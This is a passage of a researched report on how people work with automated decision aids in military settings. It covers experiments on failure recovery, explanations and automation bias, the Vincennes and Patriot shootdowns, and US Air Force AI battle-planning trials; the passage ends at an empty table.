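In other fields, people usually have more trouble recovering when automation fails. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found that a higher degree of automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but worsened situation awareness and performance after a failure. These losses were greatest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) found an example in simulated air traffic control. When the automation failed to prevent a conflict between aircraft, people using the higher-degree version took longer to resolve it.

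The submarine experiments show the same routine benefits but little sign that participants had difficulty taking over. One reason may be that participants often knew the aid had stopped, so they could resume the work at once. Someone who doesn't know will carry on as before. The 2022 experiment fits this explanation, because the clearest harm was to participants' detection of the failure.

Another possible reason is that these experiments can easily miss such a loss. A failure surprises a participant only once, so each person supplies very little data. Suppose 70 per cent of people notice a failure with one aid and 50 per cent with another. An experiment with 40 people in each group would find no significant difference about half the time. Finding no significant loss is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

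Whether the trade-off is worth accepting depends on how often the aid fails and how much a missed failure costs. Suppose that software acting by itself is always right in normal operation, but people correct only 30 per cent of its failures. With software that only recommends, people get 90 per cent of normal cases right and correct 60 per cent of failures. If f is the share of cases in which the software fails, the two systems make equally many errors when

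0.1 × (1 − f) = 0.3 × f,

or when f is 25 per cent. Below that, the software that acts by itself does better. But if an uncorrected failure is ten times as costly as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls to about 3 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why an aid with excellent average results may still be a poor choice for a submarine, where one missed warship can cost the boat.

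Experienced crews can also miss a silent failure. In 1995 the passenger ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground off Nantucket. Its satellite navigation had lost its signal, and the autopilot had steered by an increasingly wrong estimate of the ship's position for more than a day. The officers had other ways to check their position, but the display looked normal and they saw no reason to doubt it. Nobody died, but the accident cost over $7 million, according to *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* (Hinss, Brock and Roy, 2022).

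### Explanations and confidence figures

If people knew why an aid recommended something, they might be better at judging when to follow it. Researchers call this transparency. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes three levels: the software's goal, its reasons, and the predicted result of following its advice.

Loft's group has studied explanations mainly with a task in which a student, advised by software, chooses one of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission. Students used the advice more accurately when it came with more explanation, but not when it came with figures for the software's confidence. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* gives the benefit of explanation in the group's earlier studies as d = 0.43, a small to medium effect. Here d is the difference between two averages divided by a measure of how much the results vary.

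Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, gave students a task closer to a captain's. The students steered a ship to avoid a collision while software advised them which way to turn. They had learned a simplified rule of the road, which was to turn right and pass behind the other ship. Sometimes a left turn was better, but in an earlier version of the experiment students had followed correct advice to turn left only 48 per cent of the time.

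The researchers then added the rule to the software's calculation and told 72 new students that they had done so. These students followed 61 per cent of correct advice to turn left. People seem to accept advice that breaks a rule more easily if they know that the software accounts for the rule. However, the researchers changed both the calculation and the instructions, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the explanation.

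In a second experiment, with 56 students, half also saw the software's confidence in each recommendation, shown as a percentage. These students followed 75 per cent of the recommendations to turn and the others followed 72 per cent, but the difference was not significant. The confidence figures may have been too inaccurate to help.

| Difficulty of the problem | Confidence shown | Recommendations that were right |
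|---|---|---|
| Low | 75–80% | 100% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 73% |
| High | 65–69% | 58% |

The confidence figures were only slightly lower on hard problems, although the advice was wrong on 5 of 12. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against confidence figures that match the software's accuracy.

Even without useful figures, students relied on the software less when problems were hard, following 81 per cent of its advice on the easiest problems and 64 per cent on the hardest. This was sensible, since the advice was worse on hard problems, but the researchers had expected people to rely on the software most when they found the problem difficult.

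An explanation can also fail because people can already see what it describes. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment, led by the psychologist Colleen Patton, in which participants tried to find a hostile ship among six. The hostile ship either hunted the participant's ship by closing in on it or shadowed it by copying its movements. All the ships also moved at random about a quarter of the time. The participant moved, watched how the others responded and decided when to stop, much as a submarine crew turns the boat to learn more about a contact.

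After the first five moves, an aid highlighted the ship most likely to be hostile. Half of the 126 participants also saw a reason, for example that ship 2 had been shadowing them for 13 of the last 15 moves. The reasons raised average trust in the aid from 5.0 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale but had no significant effect on accuracy. Participants who chose the right ship named its behaviour correctly 93 per cent of the time, with or without the reasons, so they had little to learn from the reasons. Participants accepted wrong advice at least as often with the reasons as without them. A navy that tested only its crews' trust in the aid would have preferred the version with reasons, even though it did not significantly improve accuracy.

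Reading the reasons also takes time. Participants who saw them spent an average of 2.3 seconds on the step where the reasons first appeared, up from 1.7 on the step before. This delay hardly matters when a crew is following a distant contact for hours, but it could when several contacts are close. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, point out that time pressure can make people use an aid less accurately and increase their workload. An explanation used under time pressure would have to be short enough to take in at a glance.

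### Is a person with an aid better than the aid alone?

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 on a scale similar to Cohen's d, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The losses were mainly in decision tasks. Whether the AI gave explanations or confidence figures made no significant difference.

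Combining people with an AI tended to produce better results than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

A little algebra shows why it is hard to improve on a good aid. Suppose that the aid is right with probability a. When its advice is correct, the person rejects it with probability x. When its advice is wrong, the person rejects it and finds the right answer with probability y. Together they are right with probability

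a(1 − x) + (1 − a)y.

This is higher than a only if

y/x > a/(1 − a).

If an aid is right 90 per cent of the time, a person can improve on its accuracy only by being more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong recommendation as to reject a right one. The required ratio rises as the aid becomes more accurate.

The experiments by Patton and Pharmer provide enough data for a rough test. The table uses the rate at which people rejected wrong advice as the upper limit for y, because some people who rejected it will still have chosen a wrong answer.

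| Experiment | Aid's accuracy | Correct advice rejected | Wrong advice rejected | Highest possible y/x | y/x needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile ship | 87% | about 11% | 29% | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Collision, first experiment | 87.5% | 28% | 32% | 1.1 | 7 |
| Collision, second experiment | 75% | 25% | 43% | 1.8 | 3 |

In all three, participants would have done better to follow every recommendation. In the first collision experiment, they were barely more likely to reject wrong advice than right advice.

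The scores in the hostile-ship experiment are consistent with this. Participants were right about half the time without the aid and 75 per cent of the time with it, while the aid picked the right ship 87 per cent of the time. Part of the gap between participants and the aid comes from the scoring, because participants also had to say correctly whether the ship was hunting or shadowing. Someone who always followed the aid and named the behaviour correctly 93 per cent of the time would have scored about 81 per cent. Participants lost most of the remaining six points by rejecting more good advice than bad.

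Participants' moves also affected how good the advice was. If they happened to move in the same direction as a patrolling ship, the aid could misclassify that ship as one shadowing them. In simulations, the aid reached 94 per cent accuracy after about 24 moves, but participants using it stopped after 16 on average. They could probably have got better advice by waiting, though on a submarine the growing risk of detection might justify stopping early.

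An aid's average accuracy does not determine how useful it is. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* describes a periscope simulator in which 98 undergraduates identified ships with an aid that was right half the time. It was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. It was also right about 67 per cent of the near ships and 33 per cent of the distant ones. These figures fit together only if, in haze, the aid was right about every near ship and wrong about every distant one. A participant who worked this out would know exactly when to ignore the aid. According to the paper's title, meaningful communication helped people match their trust to the aid's accuracy, but superficial human-like features did not.

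Experienced officers, who routinely check software's results against the raw data, may be much more selective than students. They may also know about things that the software doesn't take into account, such as a faulty sensor. But there seem to be no published measurements of x and y for submarine officers, so it is unclear whether an officer's veto would improve or worsen a good aid's results.

### Lost practice and long watches

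People can come to depend on an aid even if it makes no decisions. Salamon and colleagues put 81 novices in a virtual control room and asked them to point towards a contact shown on a bearing plot. This is difficult because north is always in the middle of the plot, whichever way the boat is heading. During 40 training trials, half of the participants also saw the plot wrapped around them, so that each bearing appeared in its real direction.

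When the boat was not heading roughly north, people with the wrapped display were about 20 degrees more accurate than those without it. After the researchers removed the display, the same people were about 14 degrees less accurate than the group that had never had it.

The second figure probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers analysed only the 65 people who did better than chance during training, 38 of the 41 with the display and 27 of the 40 without it. This excluded more of the weakest performers from the group without the display. Within the aided group, people who had looked at both the ordinary plot and the wrapped display during training showed no loss afterwards. However, they had chosen where to look, so they may simply have been better at the task.

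Patton and colleagues also found that participants did worse in two final trials without the aid than in the unaided trials at the start, despite having done 16 trials with the aid in between. The difference was significant across the 126 participants, although two trials per person is very little data.

These participants were still learning when the aid appeared, so it may have kept them from acquiring a skill rather than weakened one they already had. The risk may be small for a captain with 15 years at sea. It is greater for a new sonar operator who trains with the aid from the first day and may later be the experienced person expected to catch its mistakes.

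Real watches also last longer than a student's session. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 active-duty military personnel formally trained to search sonar images of the seabed for threats. They worked through four sessions over about 24 hours without sleep, caffeine or nicotine. In three of the sessions, software circled possible targets, and the operator had to accept or reject each circle. The software missed some real targets and circled some harmless objects.

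The operators' accuracy with the software did not decline during the night. But they trusted it less, although it was working as before, and they became worse at judging which of their own answers were right. This matters because an operator's stated confidence helps to determine what the navy sends to investigate or destroy an object. A report marked "very confident" at seven in the morning may give a commander less information than one marked the same way the day before.

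The experiment doesn't show that the software kept accuracy up. Each person worked without it only once, at seven in the morning or six in the evening, when they were still fairly alert. Because nobody worked unaided late at night, we can't tell how much accuracy would have fallen without the software. It plausibly would have fallen, because fatigue makes people miss things. In one study that Hinss and colleagues review, extremely tired professional train drivers more often failed to act when they should have.

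### Learned systems under water

Most of the aids in these experiments did not use machine learning. The aid for finding hostile ships counted how often each ship had moved as a hunter or a shadower would, and the collision software added up three penalties. A trained network could be more accurate, but people would still have to decide when to trust its output, which would be harder to explain.

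Some automated systems already in service do similar work. Smith and colleagues modelled their software on a system that helps US operators search the seabed, and matched its rates of hits and false alarms, which are secret. In December 2023, Australia, Britain and the United States announced that they would use common AI algorithms to process data from sonobuoys on their P-8A patrol aircraft. These decision aids help with detection and classification but don't choose how to attack.

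Other uses of AI are further from the control room. In December 2025, the US Navy announced a $448 million programme to bring AI software into shipbuilding, starting with submarines. The Navy said one shipyard had cut a planning task from 160 hours to under ten minutes. A mistake in a construction schedule can be serious, but people have time to check it and no enemy is trying to cause it.

In 2025 the *South China Morning Post* reported that Meng Hao and colleagues, engineers at a Chinese helicopter research institute, had simulated an AI-directed hunt for a submarine. The AI system combined data from several kinds of sensor, planned the search and advised human operators. The simulated submarine could manoeuvre and use decoys, but had only about a 5 per cent chance of escaping.

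A search system's performance in simulation depends heavily on how the simulation begins. Suppose a submarine is detected once and then flees at up to 10 knots in an unknown direction. If the hunters arrive after an hour, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square nautical miles. If they arrive after ten minutes, the circle is only about 9 square nautical miles. The same system could therefore look excellent or mediocre depending on the delay its designers assumed.

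The result also depends on how far away the sensors can detect the submarine and how well its captain commands it. A simulated captain who follows fixed rules is an easier opponent than one who has studied the search system. In Go, for example, KataGo lost to opponents that had learned its weaknesses. The 5 per cent figure is evidence that the system beat the submarines in that simulation, but we can't infer from it how often a real submarine with an experienced captain would escape.

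There appears to be no published contest between a learned policy and an experienced submarine commander. One of the closest examples is a game DARPA released in 2011, in which members of the public used an uncrewed ship to follow a submarine in a simulation. DARPA wanted to use the players' best tactics in the software of a real vessel, so the players were teaching the software rather than competing against it. Navies may have held such contests in secret. They would have good reason not to publish the results, because a useful account would have to include the distance at which each side could hear the other.

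## USS Vincennes and Patriot: crews, air-defence systems and mistaken targets

The students who tested decision aids sometimes rejected good advice or followed bad advice, and air-defence crews have made both mistakes with live missiles. In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew believed was diving towards them, although the ship's computers were recording a steady climb. In 2003 US Army crews using the Patriot missile system shot down two friendly jets after the system wrongly reported incoming missiles.

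Engineers wrote the rules that Patriot and Aegis, the combat system on *Vincennes*, used to track and classify aircraft, so neither system was a learned policy. The two cases are therefore evidence about how people work with a machine under pressure and what happens when its rules are applied in conditions the designers did not plan for.

### Seven minutes on *Vincennes*

On the morning of 3 July 1988, *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz and had entered Iranian waters. When one of its two main guns jammed, the ship turned so hard to aim the other that books fell off the desks in the control room. Meanwhile, Iran Air Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late for Dubai from a shared civil and military airport.

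Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, and his team used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct what happened. The times below are local and come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

| Time | Distance (nautical miles) | Height recorded by Aegis (feet) | Events on *Vincennes* |
|---|---|---|---|
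| 10:17 | 47 | 900 | Radar detects the aircraft, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | The identification supervisor reports a military code, and the crew hear "F-14" |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship tells its headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles. An officer suggests that the aircraft may be an airliner |
| 10:22 | 20 | about 10,000 | The captain, Will Rogers, decides to wait |
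| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 | Soon afterwards, an operator begins reporting that the aircraft is descending |
| 10:24:05 | 12 | about 12,400 | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 10:24:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits |

All 290 people on board died. Rogers had known about the aircraft for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. It had not answered any of the ship's radio warnings.

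### How a climbing airliner became a diving fighter

An aircraft's transponder answers radio queries with a code. Flight 655 sent a code in Mode III, which both civil and military aircraft use, and Aegis recorded no other code from it. But the identification supervisor reported a code in Mode II, a military mode that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

Investigators think the first error began when the supervisor matched a genuine code from a military aircraft on the ground to Flight 655. His separate readout picked up replies from a chosen distance. When he selected Flight 655 as it took off, the readout was set to the distance of the airport. It did not follow the airliner, and he left it there for almost 90 seconds. Unusual atmospheric conditions that day could have carried a signal from the runway to the ship.

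The reports of a descent are harder to explain. The inquiry attributed them mainly to "scenario fulfilment", which means unconsciously bending new information to fit a story one already believes. The operator who gave most of these reports was sure that an F-14 was attacking, and he used every gap in the conversation to remind the others of it. The inquiry also thought he might have confused two numbers on his display and read out the aircraft's distance, which was falling, as its height.

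*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, gives a third possibility. *Vincennes* had first labelled the airliner as track 4474. Aegis then switched it to 4131, the number a nearby US frigate, *Sides*, was using. Soon afterwards, 4474 passed to a distant US Navy aircraft that was coming in to land on a carrier. Anyone who asked for 4474 would then have received the wrong aircraft's height and speed.

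The official timeline partly supports this idea. At 10:22 one operator called up 4474 for five seconds, when it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, though it was about 380. But the system dropped 4474 forty seconds after that check, apparently before Rogers heard that the aircraft was descending. The mix-up might have first led the crew to think the airliner was descending, but it can't easily explain why the reports continued.

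The displays made any such mistake harder to notice. The large screens in front of the captain could not show an aircraft's height. Operators could read the current height on their own consoles, but nothing showed whether it was rising or falling, so they had to remember an earlier figure and compare. According to *Machine Failing*, Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had argued fiercely in the 1970s for a rate-of-climb indicator. The 153-page official report never mentions RCA.

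Several other people on *Vincennes* remembered a descent, but they may not have reached that conclusion independently. Suppose an operator is nine times as likely to report a descent when an aircraft is descending as when it isn't. Four independent reports would multiply the odds of a descent by 9⁴, or 6,561. If three of the operators were only repeating the first, the four reports together should multiply the odds by only nine. A captain hearing four reports can't easily tell whether they are independent.

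The officer who advised Rogers on air defence could have checked the height, which was shown correctly on the console directly in front of him. He told investigators that he trusted the people reporting to him and "had no reason to doubt them". He was also responsible for talking to headquarters by radio, and a less experienced officer had taken over his usual post. The tapes show this replacement repeatedly pressing "engage" when the system required a choice of weapon.

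The crew of *Sides*, which had a less advanced combat system and was not fighting gunboats, saw the aircraft climbing. Two of them remembered identifying it as a civilian flight, and the captain judged it no threat to his ship. Their information did not reach Rogers in time.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. General Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, wrote that the last report may have been pivotal. Admiral Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the reports were unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft would still have been approaching without answering warnings. Fogarty concluded that Rogers acted prudently on what he was told, but might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. The tapes are stronger evidence than these verdicts, because the armed forces were judging their own people and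 the endorsements put much of the blame on Iran.

Crowe's first public account repeated the crew's mistakes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he said the aircraft was diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and was outside its normal air corridor. Several operators remembered a height of 7,800 feet, which matches the airliner's height about half a minute after the missile hit it.

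### Two Patriot shootdowns

Patriot crews in 2003 made the opposite mistake. They accepted what the system reported when it was wrong.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if a person authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that Patriot's designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything arriving there in a nuclear war would have been hostile, but Patriot watches lower airspace, where friendly aircraft also fly.

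Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The battery's display had shown the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the Patriot crew.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains why Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Patriot compared each object's flight path and other features with written criteria. Those for anti-radiation missiles covered models from all over the world and were so broad that the Tornado's descent fitted them. A reply from the Tornado's transponder to a coded query would have prevented the error, but the transponder had probably lost power without warning the aircrew. The battery could also have tried a simpler code that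 all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had poor information about other air traffic.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, three minutes passed between the classification and the Tornado's destruction, so the false classification may have been on the screen for longer than the crew's minute. The Ministry of Defence found that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's path changed. But the British board of inquiry reported that the US Army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

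After this, commanders tried to add a human check. Hawley writes that they left Patriot in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so it couldn't fire until someone made them ready. On 2 April, two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile. The officer in charge at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare, but the system was still in automatic mode and fired at once. The missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

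Accounts differ on what Patriot had detected. An archived press report in the AI Incident Database summarises the US military's finding that the battery and the command centre both mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley says that radar interference created a false missile track where there was no object, and that the interceptor, searching for the missile with its own sensor, found the F/A-18 nearby. *Machine Failing* adds that such "ghost tracks" could appear when Patriot radars close to each other followed the same aircraft. If so, the second battery's report did little to confirm the first, because both came from the same interference.

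NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the investigation's statement that the staff "had to quickly launch" an interceptor. An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer for not stopping the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the evidence was much clearer in hindsight and the crew had done what the Army trained them to do.

### Rare mistakes and trained trust

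Patriot also did much of what the Army wanted. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, according to Aviation Week's *DSB sees three main shortfalls in Patriot missile system*. It also engaged the two friendly jets, so two of its eleven engagements, or 18 per cent, were mistakes.

A system can have a very low error rate per flight and still produce a figure like that. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign. Two shootdowns amount to roughly one in every 20,000 sorties, though many of those aircraft never came near a Patriot battery. In general, the share of alarms that are false is

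F × e / (F × e + M),

where F is the number of friendly flights, e is the chance that the system mistakes one for a missile, and M is the number of real missiles, assuming it detects them all. With 41,000 flights, a chance of 1 in 20,500 and nine missiles, the result is 2/11. If only one real missile had come, two of the three alarms would have been false. A crew that hears that the system is 99.99 per cent accurate may not realise this.

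Hawley argues that the Army prepared its crews badly. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, it cut training and used less experienced crews. Exercises rewarded crews for carrying out drills correctly but gave them little practice in noticing when the system was wrong. Hawley had warned about these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, which he, Mares and Giammanco later developed in *The Human Side of Automation* (2005). They write that automation had changed the operator's job from controlling the weapon to supervising it, and that the Army did not properly understand what the new job required.

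Hawley has an obvious reason to see the shootdowns as proof that he was right, but the British board reached a similar conclusion about training, and later evidence also supports him. The Army Research Laboratory reported that during preparations for a software test in 2005 and 2006, crews were completing their training events without meeting the performance objectives. In 2013 DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, still judged that training did not prepare operators for complex engagements.

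### Displays that compare explanations

The shootdown of Flight 655 led the US Navy to start a research programme in 1990 called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Its researchers built a prototype display for a ship's captain and the officer who directs the fight. They assumed that experienced officers usually decide by recognition, as in Klein's model, but that when the evidence doesn't fit a familiar pattern, they try to build a story that explains it. The display was meant to support both ways of reasoning.

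One part plotted each aircraft's height and distance over time, so an officer could quickly see whether it was climbing. Another part, the "basis for assessment", let the officer choose an explanation and then listed the evidence for it, the evidence against it and the assumptions it needed. For Flight 655, the evidence for "attacking F-14" would have included the closing course and the unanswered warnings. The evidence against it would have included the steady climb and the lack of any fighter radar signal. One assumption would have been that the military code came from this aircraft. Choosing "airliner" would have rearranged the same facts, and the unanswered warnings would then have needed an explanation, such as a busy pilot who was not listening to that frequency.

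In 1996 Richard Kelly, Jeffrey Morrison and Susan Hutchins reported a test in which eight teams of experienced Navy officers worked through simulated encounters in crowded coastal waters, using their normal system either alone or with the prototype. With the prototype, the teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early, needed fewer conversations to clarify what was happening, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

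These officers were much more like the real users than the students in most experiments on decision aids are, although eight teams is a small sample. The results suggest that the display reduced failures to notice or respond to a real threat. They are weaker evidence about the error on *Vincennes*, which was firing on a harmless aircraft. A display that only made officers readier to act would also increase defensive actions, and it might increase attacks on airliners. To distinguish better judgement from greater readiness to act, a test has to include many harmless aircraft that look threatening and count how often each team fires on them.

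Marvin Cohen and colleagues, who worked on the same programme, tried to change how officers think by teaching them to state the story behind their assessment and look for what it left unexplained. The officers then had to imagine that an infallible crystal ball had told them the story was false, and find another explanation. Trained officers noticed more conflicting evidence and thought of more alternatives than untrained ones. This process takes time, so Cohen's group also taught officers to ask first whether the risk of waiting was acceptable. Rogers asked himself something similar at 20 miles and did wait, but he used the time to fight the gunboats and heard only more evidence for the story he already had.

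### Who defers to a machine?

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output when checking it oneself would have shown it was wrong. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado is a doubtful example because they had few ways to check. Experiments can make sure that participants have a way to check.

In 1998 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues put professional airline pilots in a simulator and gave them a false warning of an engine fire. The pilots shut the engine down even though the other instruments showed it was healthy, and many later remembered signs of fire that the simulator had never displayed. Their false memories closely resemble those of the *Vincennes* operators who remembered Flight 655 at 7,800 feet. But on *Vincennes* the false belief spread mostly from person to person, so people can make the same mistake when the source they trust is a colleague.

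In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from a human analyst or an AI. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew the most. The pattern fits Hawley's complaint about short courses that teach trust in a system before its limits, although the survey participants risked nothing by being wrong, unlike a Patriot crew whose lives may be in danger.

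Participants also gave way to worthless advice in experiments that Colin Holbrook and colleagues published in 2024. They decided whether to attack targets in a simulated drone mission, and a robot then agreed or disagreed at random. They usually changed their minds when it disagreed.

Officials don't always defer to a machine more than to a person. In 2023 Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more often than the same prediction from a human expert. The civil servants took part soon after a scandal over the use of an algorithm to help accuse families of benefit fraud, which may have made them more careful.

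In a more recent trial, from 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues had 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnose written cases with advice from a language model. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for those whose advice was correct. A general course on AI evidently didn't protect them from the errors, though it may have reduced the harm. Few published experiments of this kind seem to involve serving officers, and one that did would be more useful to a navy than another large survey.

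### Keeping people in, or taking them out

A common response to the Patriot shootdowns is to give people more control. SpaceNews reports that a Pentagon advisory panel thought the system had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets.

On *Vincennes*, people made every important judgement. Headquarters also approved the plan to fire, but its approval added almost no protection against error because it knew only what *Vincennes* had reported. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado decided to fire with the wrong label on their screen and a minute to question it. In the second Patriot shootdown, the officer who was supposed to decide whether to fire didn't realise that his order would cause the system to fire, so the check was mainly a formality.

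A person involved in a decision is useful only if they have evidence that the machine or the rest of the team has not already interpreted, and enough time to use it. The crew of the USS *Sides* had such evidence in 1988. In 2003, a working link to other units might have provided it to the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. Hawley doubts that motivating operators better would be enough, because people are bad at watching a reliable system for hours and then correcting it within a minute.

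A more recent incident also counts against relying on human judgement alone. On 22 December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* mistook two returning F/A-18s for hostile targets and fired at them, hitting one. The captain's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the investigation quoted by Task & Purpose. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes someone calling over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer supervising the battle did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

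Flight 655 makes a better case than the Patriot incidents for removing people from the decision to fire, since Aegis had the airliner's correct height and code. But Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and someone would have had to write a rule for when to fire. A rule to shoot at any "assumed enemy" that ignored warnings and came within 20 miles would have destroyed the airliner more than a minute sooner than Rogers did. A rule that also required a descent or a military code would have spared the airliner, but also a real attacker that climbed and sent a civilian code. The crew had been warned that attackers might disguise themselves, so even with accurate sensors, someone would have had to decide how much of that risk to accept.

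Removing the Patriot crews would have improved little. The Tornado already met the criteria for a missile, and the second engagement was automatic once the launchers were ready. After that shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire without its permission. This protected aircraft, and no ballistic missiles came, but one could have arrived before the batteries received permission. Hawley accepts that a mass missile attack would need automatic fire because people could not keep up. The sensible choice depends on how many friendly aircraft are in the area and how many missiles are coming, and both can change within a day.

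A learned classifier would face the same difficulties with supervision and rare threats, and its errors would be harder to explain. After the Tornado's loss, investigators could read Patriot's criteria and conclude that they were too broad. They would have to test a neural network on many similar flights to find out what had misled it. A network might separate jets from missiles more accurately than a few written limits on speed and descent if its training included jets with dead transponders and false tracks from interference. The engineers would have to think of those cases or have recordings of them.

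They would also need a lot of test data. If a classifier makes no mistakes on n independent friendly flights, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is under 1 in 20,000 would therefore take around 60,000 flights without an error, under conditions like those of the next war.

Recordings on that scale would be very hard to collect for submarines. A submarine crew usually has more time than Rogers did to compare explanations and check the raw data. But an unidentified submarine has no transponder to query, and a captain who calls to it, as *Vincennes* repeatedly called to Flight 655, reveals their own submarine to a possible attacker.

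## The US Air Force planning experiments of 2025 and 2026

Air battle managers direct many aircraft at once and have to plan which forces should do what, and when. The armed forces call such a plan a course of action. In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of two-week events in Las Vegas, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), to test software that helps write these plans. Serving personnel worked on the same kinds of problem as the software, so the results are among the few that compare machines with military professionals on part of their own job.

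### From a target to a plan

The Air Force has divided command and control into 52 kinds of decision, 13 of them in battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. Each event in 2025 covered one of the 13. In April, crews and software decided which actions, such as attack or rescue, were possible and permitted towards an object. In July they chose the best available weapon for a target, and in September they built a whole plan around such a choice.

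Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave the example of a bomber that could approach its target from several directions. Each route has its own risks and may need different support, such as refuelling, surveillance or attacks on air defences. The planner has to choose the support and coordinate the timing.

At the first event, battle managers worked through a scenario with only their usual tools, then through similar scenarios with software that the visiting companies had written during the event. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that average decision time fell to a seventh and that the software produced three times as many valid answers. But the crews worked without the software first, so some of the gain in speed may have come from practice. The Air Force could have separated the two effects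 by having half the crews start with the software.

Only an outline of the criteria for a good plan is public. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025), which invited companies to the September event, lists speed, correctness, completeness and user experience. Officials later described plans as "viable and tactically valid", which seems to mean that the chosen forces could do the job under the stated conditions. The Air Force hasn't published the marking scheme or the number of judges, and it is not known whether the judges could tell which plans came from software.

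The Air Force hasn't identified the companies or explained how their tools work, so it is unclear how much of the planning came from trained networks and how much from rules that people wrote.

### Faster by how much?

Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software in the July 2025 experiment made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone. It was about as accurate as they were. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer who worked on the programme, told reporters that some of its plans were not completely viable. His comment can be consistent with the accuracy result, because people's plans contain mistakes too.

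In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general gave the example that the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a cloudy day. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* reports that some wrong answers arose because the Air Force had not given the software any weather data. A battle manager would consider the weather without being told to, so battle managers and software can make quite different errors even when their error rates are equal.

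Software can also repeat one error many times. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 per cent of the time, and a single correction to its program would have raised that to more than 90 per cent. If such a tool gave a commander a hundred options, dozens might fail for the same reason.

Reported figures for the software's speed differ. The general said that people took about 16 minutes to produce three options and the software took about eight seconds to produce ten. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated from these figures that the software was 400 times as fast. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Ohlund put the difference at sixteen-fold.

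| Measure | People | Software | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
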